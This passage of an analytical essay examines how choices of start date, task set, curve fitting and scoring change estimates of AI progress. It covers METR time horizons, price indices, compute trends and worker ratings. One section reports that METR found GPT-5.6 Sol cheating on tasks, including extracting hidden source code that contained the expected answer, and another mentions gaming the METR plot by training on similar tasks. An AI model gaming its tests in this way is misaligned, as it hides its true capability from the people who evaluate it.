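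Wu and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the 2023 study, list 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. The studies are not all independent, since twenty use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, which is also the source of SciSciNet. Studies that don't rely on citations are stronger evidence here. One analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, which missing citations can't explain. Another compared car models from 2014 to 2023 and found that earlier models were more disruptive. That result could have the same weakness as the patent data, since the first cars in the data have no recorded predecessors.

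In a study of 41 million papers, the share with a positive disruption index fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. So the average paper can become less disruptive without any fall in the number of breakthroughs.

### Keeping only the record-setters

With AI, analysts often ignore the average and plot only record-setting models. If $x_i$ is the score of the $i$-th model released, the record after $n$ models is

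$$M_n = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

A chart of record scores can never fall, because a new model either beats the record or leaves it unchanged. If every company released worse models for a year, the chart would show no decline. A slowdown can appear only as smaller steps between records or longer gaps between them.

The most recent gap is especially easy to miss. Suppose the record time horizon is 1 hour at month 0 and doubles at months 6, 12 and 18, and then nobody sets a record for a year. A line through the record-setting models still gives a doubling time of six months, because a month without a record adds no point to the chart. But over the full 30 months, the record doubled only three times, or once every ten months on average. Plotting the best score to date for every day would show the flat stretch, so it helps to prepare the data in more than one way, as Epoch AI did.

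Records can also rise when there is no underlying progress. If every model's score were an independent random draw from the same distribution, the $n$-th model would set a record with probability $1/n$, and 100 models would produce about five records on average. Most of these would come early, so the chart would look like a technology that improved quickly and then slowed. AI systems have improved far too much for luck to be the main explanation, but luck can still affect estimates of the pace. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, wide enough that chance could easily decide which of two similar models holds the record. If companies release more models each year, a lucky high score also becomes more likely.

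### The same releases under other rules

Here is an invented example with two developers, A and B, whose flagship models appear alongside smaller, cheaper ones:

| Month | Time horizons of new models (hours) | Record | A's flagship | Median new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 (A) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 (A) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 (B), 2, 2 | 8 | – | 2 |
| 24 | 16 (B), 6 (A), 3, 3, 3 | 16 | 6 | 3 |

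The record doubles every six months throughout. Developer A's flagships improve fourfold in the first year but only 1.5-fold in the second. The median new model is worse at month 24 than at month 12 because companies have started selling small models. A chart of both developers' flagships would leave out the small models but keep A's 6-hour model, so its trend line would rise a little more slowly than the record.

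Each rule suits a different question. Records show what the best available system can do, while the median better reflects the typical product. A chart of one developer's models avoids some differences between companies, but it can't separate a slowdown in the field from that company falling behind. A chart of flagships excludes models not built to compete at the frontier, but someone has to decide which models count as flagships. Restricting any of these charts to public models adds another selection rule.

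*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects METR's time horizon at 80% success to 2030 using only the 10 of 32 models in METR's data whose names contain "gpt". This rule keeps four versions of GPT-4 released after the original, and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. It leaves out every model from other companies, as well as OpenAI's own o-series, which included the first reasoning models.

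This unusual rule barely changed the result. The 10 GPT models gave a doubling time of about 7 months, and all 32 models gave 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. Over five years, a quantity grows 380-fold if it doubles every 7 months and 450-fold if it doubles every 6.8 months. Across the 95% interval, five-year growth ranges from about 200-fold to about 1,000-fold. The uncertainty in the fit to all 32 models therefore matters much more than the choice between the two samples.

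The results are so close partly because both samples start with GPT-2 in February 2019 and end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The earliest and latest points have the most influence on the slope of a straight line, so removing models from the middle often changes the slope little. But those models can matter a great deal for detecting a change of pace. The GPT sample has no model between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and the two from August 2025. The first reasoning models came out during that gap, so the GPT sample alone can't show whether progress sped up then or only later.

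## How much does the starting date change the measured rate?

METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon is growing depend heavily on the first year in the fit. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three time windows on both the old set and the new one. The last column converts the doubling times for the new set into growth per year.

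| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

A trend measured from 2024 has more than twice as many doublings per year as one measured from 2019. Extrapolated one year ahead, the two trends differ by a factor of almost five.

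The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals, which it states for only three of the six figures. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and the attempts at each task, so they show how much the doubling time might change with a new set of tasks. They don't include uncertainty about the starting date, so we can't use the interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023 to judge whether 2023 is a sensible year to start.

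### Why a short window is more current but noisier

A straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale averages the pace over the whole window. Growth in the middle counts most, because it raises all the later points, while growth near the end raises only the last few. Suppose that models are evenly spaced in time and the pace changes once, a fraction $f$ of the way through the window. The later pace then has a weight in the average of

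$$w = (1-f)^2(1+2f)$$

If the window runs from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025 and the pace changes at the start of 2024, $f$ is 5/7 and $w$ is about 0.20, so the last two years make up 29% of the window but get only 20% of the weight. If the time horizon doubled every 8 months until 2024 and every 3 months afterwards, the fitted doubling time would be about 6 months, twice the doubling time at the end of the window. METR has tested more models from recent years than from early ones, so its fit gives recent growth more weight than this example does, but the fitted rate over a long window still lags behind a change of pace.

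Dropping the early models removes the lag, but it also removes a lot of information. If the logarithms of the measured horizons scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the slope for $n$ evenly spaced models over $T$ years is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the window halves $T$ and, if models come out at a constant rate, also halves $n$, so the standard error becomes about 2.8 times as large. METR's intervals also widen when the window is shorter, even though they reflect only the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the interval's width is 31% of the doubling time for models since 2019 and 50% for models since 2023.

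The effect of switching to new tasks also depended on the starting date. The switch shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21% and the one since 2024 by 19%, but left the one since 2019 unchanged. This is partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the longest fit uses their old scores in both versions. Among the later models, two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their measured horizons, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-4 is near the start of the fit since 2023 and GPT-5 is near the end, so both changes make the line steeper.

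METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different underlying trend. It describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new tasks, but the 20% is the reduction in doubling time. The number of doublings per year is 26% higher.

### Two starting dates seven weeks apart

With a very short window, the choice of a single model can decide whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR's January table gives them horizons of 60 and 320 minutes. The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of doublings:

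$$\frac{273}{\log_2(320/60)} = \frac{273}{2.42} \approx 113 \text{ days}$$

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes, on 16 April 2025, 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measuring from o3 gives 1.40 doublings in 222 days, or 158 days per doubling. METR's figure for models since 2023 is 131 days per doubling, so progress appears to have sped up when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but slowed down when measured from o3.

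The table adds two other starting points. All four rows end with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Starting model | Release date | Horizon in minutes, with interval | Doublings | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 6.5 | 151 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 2.4 | 113 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 1.4 | 158 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 0.6 | 188 |

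The rate measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from the rate measured from o3 because the measured horizon doubled in the seven weeks between the two releases. Only the window that starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes this jump.

Each of these slopes is calculated from only two models, leaving out those in between, so an error in either horizon directly affects the result. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. That is more than two doublings, about as much as the horizon grew in the nine months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the doubling time is 72 to 259 days measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 83 days to more than four years measured from o3. These ranges are probably too wide, because the models attempted the same tasks, and an unusually hard set would lower all their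 horizons. But even if the error in the number of doublings were half as large, both ranges would still include 131 days, so neither comparison is good evidence of a change of pace.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time is 115 days starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 137 days starting from o3. Both are shorter than the old figure of 165 days for models since 2023, so the apparent slowdown after o3 shows up only on the new tasks.

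METR then corrected the horizons in March 2026 for an error that its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) traces to regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If we cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and leave the starting models unchanged, the doubling time becomes 130 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 205 days from o3, and the apparent acceleration disappears. This is an extreme case, and the correction would also change the 131-day figure, but it shows that a modelling error of this size can change how we read a nine-month trend.

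The small number of tasks is another weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the horizons of leading models in 2025 fell between 1 and 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could improve its results by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. If this made the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 look 50% longer than it is, the error would be 0.58 doublings. That would be 9% of the measured growth since GPT-4, but 24% of the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 42% of the growth since o3.

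Two-point comparisons are common because they are easy to make. In a January note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) mentions in passing that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it introduced the measure. This implies a doubling time of about 106 days. METR also warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Choosing the start after seeing the data

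An analyst who picks the date when progress seems to take off on a chart will usually overstate the change. Suppose a technology's true time horizon is 1 hour at the start, 4 hours after one year and 16 hours after two, so that it doubles every 6 months throughout. If the middle measurement is too low by half a doubling, at 2.8 hours, the first year seems to contain 1.5 doublings, one every 8 months, and the second year 2.5 doublings, one every 4.8 months. This single error lowers the measured rate in the first year and raises it in the second.

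Low points like this one make attractive starting dates because the contrast between before and after is greatest there. A series with many models will usually contain at least one such point by chance. Even if the pace really has changed, choosing the date with the sharpest contrast tends to exaggerate the change. Formal breakpoint tests can correct for this search over dates, but a simpler safeguard is to fix the date and wait for new data.

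METR's 2024 starting date can be roughly checked against later models. METR suggested in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024. The models available then prompted that idea, so only later ones can test it independently. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 study, to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 113 days. This is shorter than the 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The later models therefore support the view that recent progress was faster than the long-run average, but suggest that 89 days may be too short. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only two points with wide intervals.

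### What has changed since January

Estimates for the longer windows barely changed after METR added more models and made its correction. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 131 days since 2023. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results file and covers 26 models through April 2026, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 and 129 days. These figures don't show the separate effects of the added models and the correction.

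A window limited to the newest models is also less reliable, because METR's tasks are becoming too easy for them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the set that take people 8 hours or more, METR has timed people on only five and relies on estimates for the rest. Someone who starts the fit in late 2025 to get the most current rate would therefore depend almost entirely on the least reliable measurements.

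### The price of AI services

The starting date also affects estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper. Zhu (2026) constructed price indices for AI services that handle text and code in *The Price of Intelligence*. Developers charge for these services by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The per-token price combines the list prices for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model returns) in a three-to-one ratio.

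New models often cost about as much as the older models they outperform. An index that follows the price of each existing model misses this improvement, so Zhu also estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and fitted the regression

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the price of listing $e$ (one model sold by one provider) in month $t$, and $\theta_e$ is the model's capability. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra price of a more capable model, and $\varepsilon_{et}$ is the error. $\delta_t$ captures how prices change from month to month at a given level of capability. If it falls, the same capability has become cheaper.

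Zhu ran this regression on a rolling window, usually 13 months long, that moves forward one month at a time. Each regression contributes only the price change between its last two months, and Zhu chains these changes together to make the index. With a 13-month window, the first change is between months 12 and 13 of the data, so a longer window makes the index start later.

Zhu calculated the price per task by multiplying a model's price per token by the number of output tokens it uses to complete a fixed set of evaluation tasks. Because reasoning models use more tokens, the price per task can rise even when the price per token falls. The company Artificial Analysis measured the token counts in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to all earlier months, so the index doesn't reflect any changes in a model's token use over time.

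The first version of the paper, from August 2026, had these results:

| Regression window | Unit | Period covered | Change in log price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | token | September 2025 – August 2026 | −0.51 |
| 7 months | task | September 2025 – August 2026 | +0.49 |
| 13 months | token | January 2025 – August 2026 | −0.73 |
| 13 months | task | March 2026 – August 2026 | −0.92 |

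A log change of $x$ multiplies the price by $e^x$. With the 7-month window, the price per task rose 63% a year. With the 13-month window, it fell 60% a year, faster than the price per token did.

The per-task data cover only 17 months, so the longer window leaves five monthly changes, all after March 2026. Both results could be right if the price per task more than doubled between September and March and then fell by about a third. We can't take this calculation literally, because each window also estimates its own value of $\beta$, but it does show that the two windows describe different periods. The 13-month comparison has a similar problem, because it uses five months of task prices but 19 months of token prices.

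Zhu's rule was to use the longest window for which the two series share at least 12 monthly points. This selected the 7-month window, and Zhu did not treat the 13-month result as evidence. But even the 7-month estimate was too imprecise to show whether the price per task had risen, with an interval from −0.45 to +1.39. In the August version, Zhu claimed only that the price per task had fallen less than the price per token. The estimated difference was 0.98, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.95, which barely excludes zero.

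A revised version, dated November 2026, no longer makes that claim. All the intervals for the per-task rates now include zero, and Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a fall in the price per task after adjusting for quality. The price may still have fallen. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task series include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, too few to test this estimate.

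There is better evidence that the price per token has fallen, although the size of the fall still depends on the dates. The revised version gives three estimates with the same method:

| Period | Fall in log price per year, with 95% interval | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 – July 2026 | 0.51 (0.11–0.89) | 40% |
| February 2025 – July 2026 | 0.43 (0.06–0.78) | 35% |
| January 2025 – August 2026 | 0.73 (0.31–1.12) | 52% |

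Starting one month later makes the fall smaller because prices dropped in steps. February and September 2025 together account for half of the total fall. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the index in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. An analyst who started at the end of 2025 would find no fall, because the seven monthly changes up to July 2026 add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

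Moving the end date by one month has an even bigger effect, but this is largely a data problem. Zhu took the August 2026 prices from live web pages and earlier prices from archived copies. Only nine of the 295 July listings appear among the 242 for August. When Zhu matched models across the two sources, the median price change was zero. A rule Zhu had set in advance would have kept August in the main estimate, but Zhu left it out after examining the August change, and reports the results both with and without it.

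The measured rate also depends on choices other than the dates. For the same 18 months, other ways of handling errors in the capability scores and of choosing the benchmarks that anchor the scale give yearly log falls between 0.34 and 0.89. Two of the six intervals include zero. An index that follows only existing models falls by just 0.07 a year.

### The revised trend in training compute

A much-quoted estimate of growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, shows the risk of extending a short trend. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose more than 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet, an image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go.

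Studies with longer windows found slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covered 123 systems going back to the 1950s and estimated that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, or doubling every 5 to 6 months.

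Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every 6 months multiplies it by about 1,000. Someone who extended the OpenAI trend from 2018 to 2023 would therefore have expected about 200 times as much compute as someone using the later estimate.

The starting date can explain only part of this revision, because 2010 and 2012 are close together. The later studies also included more systems and several more years of data, so the end date and the choice of cases probably mattered more. Noise was not the main problem with the 2018 estimate either, because a 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, and even a tenfold error in one system's compute would have changed the doubling time by less than a quarter. The trend could accurately describe the largest training runs up to 2018 and still be a poor guide to the next five years.

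## What changes when another quantity or scale is measured?

METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's passes and failures on a set of tasks. It then treats these estimates as given numbers in all the growth rates it publishes. A different curve, set of tasks or definition of a pass gives a different horizon. If the change affects new models more than old ones, it also alters the trend.

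### From test results to a time horizon

If several people completed a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times as its length, and if nobody did, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight. Alexander Barry, who published a sensitivity analysis for METR in March 2026, writes the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

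$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

This is a logistic curve that falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

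$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% the fraction in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1, and about a tenth of it if $\beta$ is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make a model's results most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on tasks it rarely completes, because those successes flatten the whole curve.

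A few failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalizes one failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%.

Barry edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

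### Corrections that affect only the newest models

The shortest of METR's 228 tasks takes a human one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. When Barry wrote, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had tested. Few tasks were hard enough to show where its success rate drops off, so its horizon depended more on the method than other models' horizons did. The table shows how the horizon changes under several alternative methods that Barry considers reasonable.

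| Change to the method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Effect on older models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Same steepness $\beta$ for every model | about 8 h 20 min | generally smaller |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | mostly within 5–10%, up or down |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower, as for other recent models | smaller |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | little before Claude Opus 4.5 |
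| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | not calculated |

Giving every model the same steepness has the best empirical support. When Barry fitted each method without one family of tasks at a time, the method with a shared steepness best predicted the results on the omitted family. This suggests that estimating a separate $\beta$ for each model adds more noise than information.

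The drop on private tasks comes from a few tasks. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of those five, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine. He sees the result as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

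Errors in task lengths are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of single human timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, and models that complete them get credit for longer tasks than they actually did.

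Because Barry couldn't remove these errors, he multiplied the task lengths by more random errors like them, fitted the curve again and recorded how the horizon changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, his result implies that adding as much noise again raises the horizon by a little over half on average. Extrapolating the same relationship back to zero noise gives a horizon 36% below the original. This estimate is rough at best, because the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

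These corrections mostly lower the horizons of the newest models, which flattens the trend. A correction that lowered every model's horizon by the same percentage would leave the doubling time unchanged, because all the points on a logarithmic chart would move down by the same distance. The next table shows growth from GPT-4 and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. GPT-4 stays at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, their values in METR's January table.

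| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 (days) | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 h 59 min (all tasks) | 138 | 97 |
| 7 h 11 min (private tasks) | 152 | 122 |
| 5 h 20 min (private tasks, adjusted for errors in length) | 163 | 143 |

METR's doubling time for all models since 2023 was 131 days. Compared with that, growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has sped up in the first row and slowed down in the last. Each row compares only two points, so this is weak evidence of a change in either direction. The corrections would also change the 131 days slightly.

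Barry finds that most reasonable alternative methods give results within METR's very wide confidence intervals. He thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of method, often a factor of two in each direction for a given horizon. But the confidence intervals treat errors in either direction as equally likely, and the alternatives he tested mostly lower recent 50% horizons. This is a reason to suspect that the published trend is somewhat too steep at its recent end.

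For the 80% horizon, however, errors in task lengths bias estimates downwards for old and new models alike, so correcting them would raise the whole series and change its slope much less. Tracking 80% horizons therefore avoids part of the problem, though fitting a different curve can still double a recent model's 80% horizon.

### Is every tenfold increase equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as hard for AI as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because success depends on the logarithm of human time in a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$ that can bend but never fall:

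$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI model $j$ completes a task of length $t$, $\alpha_j$ is that model's ability, and $\beta$ is a steepness common to all models. $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. If $f$ is a straight line, the equation gives METR's curve with a shared steepness. A fuller version of the method also allows a task, or a family of tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests.

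The fitted $f$ is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI models than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only a little more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon, and their success rates are close on tasks of every length.

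Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves against the straight line by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The curves predicted better on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The old and new fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding matters more for the middle of METR's chart than for its recent end.

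A flat stretch can make the horizon's growth speed up or slow down even when the underlying ability grows steadily. Suppose a tenfold increase in the horizon normally takes one unit of ability, but the increase from 3 to 30 minutes takes only a quarter of a unit. If ability rises by one unit a year, the horizon takes three months to go from 3 to 30 minutes and a year to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon's growth would therefore slow sharply after 30 minutes, even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

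Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart. They also assume for their analysis that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing for each task. When they plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ on a suitable scale, the result matched METR's series almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even though its vertical axis is, strictly speaking, mislabelled.

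The labels matter more for extrapolation. Nobody has fitted $f$ beyond about 30 hours, because the data contain no tasks longer than that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising in a straight line beyond that point. If $f$ has another flat stretch between a week and a month, the horizon could lengthen quickly across that range. If $f$ gets steeper there, the same growth in ability would lengthen the horizon more slowly.

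### What counts as a success

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In METR's standard test setup, the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model so far.

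| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | – |

Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, slightly shorter than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon was 270 hours, more than 20 times as long. That difference is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

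None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test, which is a different skill from the one the task was supposed to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

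The rule for scoring cheating can change a trend even when it is applied consistently. If models cheat more often as they improve, progress will look slower when cheating counts as failure than when it counts as success.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgment relies on the trend, it is not independent evidence that the trend has continued.

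Tests that a program can mark also leave out much of what people value in work. In follow-up studies, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when METR assessed their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR's update of November 2026 includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful. A trend measured on this task would have started at zero, regardless of the time horizon for software.

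### Asking workers to judge the output

The fastest doubling time in this literature comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), who prefer not to measure progress by doubling times. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output from people with experience of the job in question. The ratings cover 41 language models and more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. Each worker said how long the task takes and rated the output from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient without edits.

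In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models met this standard 60% of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they met it more than 70% of the time. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or about 82 days. METR's shortest estimate of the doubling time, for models released since 2024, was 89 days.

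An increase of ten percentage points in 15 months doesn't sound like such explosive growth. The explanation is that success in this study hardly depends on task length. Their equation for the log-odds of success has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + dR - b\log_{10} T$$

where $R$ is the model's release date in years, $T$ is the task length, $d$ is the yearly gain in log-odds and $b$ is how much the log-odds fall when a task gets ten times longer. To keep $p$ constant as $R$ increases, $T$ has to grow, and it doubles every

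$$\frac{b\,\log_{10}2}{d}\ \text{years}$$

Mertens and colleagues estimate the slope $b$ at 0.27. Together with the doubling time of 2.7 months, this implies a yearly gain in log-odds, $d$, of about 0.36, which is enough to raise a success rate from 60% to 70% in 15 months. When they applied the same kind of equation to METR's original data, $b$ was 1.08, four times as steep. With that slope and the same $d$, the doubling time would be about 11 months.

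With a doubling time of 2.7 months, task length grows by a factor of 47 over the 15 months of the study. The length at which leading models succeed 60% of the time would have grown from an hour and a half to about 70 hours. This growth and the ten-point rise both describe the same fitted curves. If the curve were perfectly flat, with the same success rate at every task length, an improvement from 49.8% to 50.2% would take the 50% horizon from zero to infinity.

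Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates for this reason. On that measure, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. The two measures even disagree about how the pace varies with the standard of work:

| Required quality | Doubling time of task length (months) | Time for the failure rate to halve (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.7 | 2.2–2.8 |
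| As good as an average worker | 2.4 | 2.3–3.1 |
| Better than an average worker | 1.6 | 3.2–4.5 |

Judged by task length, AI is improving fastest at producing superior work. Judged by failure rates, that is where it is improving most slowly.

The success rate is also an imperfect measure because it can't exceed 100%. Gains in percentage points must eventually shrink even if the models keep improving, so a slowdown near 100% would be weak evidence that the technology is improving more slowly. The halving time of the failure rate avoids this ceiling, but it depends on the mix of tasks in the survey.

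The true relationship with task length may also be steeper than it appears, because workers reported the task lengths from experience, and errors in their reports would flatten the measured slope. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR, which they consider implausible. They think the kind of work is a more likely explanation, since METR's tasks have definite answers, while theirs are more open-ended. Their tasks also had to fit into a single prompt, with an answer of no more than 700 words, which excludes many long projects where an early mistake ruins the later work.

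In roughly half of the 22 occupational groups, the slope of success rate against task length couldn't be distinguished from zero. In legal work, for example, the success rate was 49.8% and had no clear relationship to task length. A time horizon has little meaning for such work. METR's Kwa mentions a similar case in software, where OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's chance of completing it.

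Where human time predicts success, measuring a different domain can change the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found similar exponential growth across several domains. A 100-fold difference is 6.6 doublings, so two domains with the same growth rate can still be years apart.

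### Does capability have a unit?

Lewis argues that neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures capability itself, because capability has no natural unit. To say that progress has become twice as fast, we need a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. Scores on a maths test don't give us a scale like this. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

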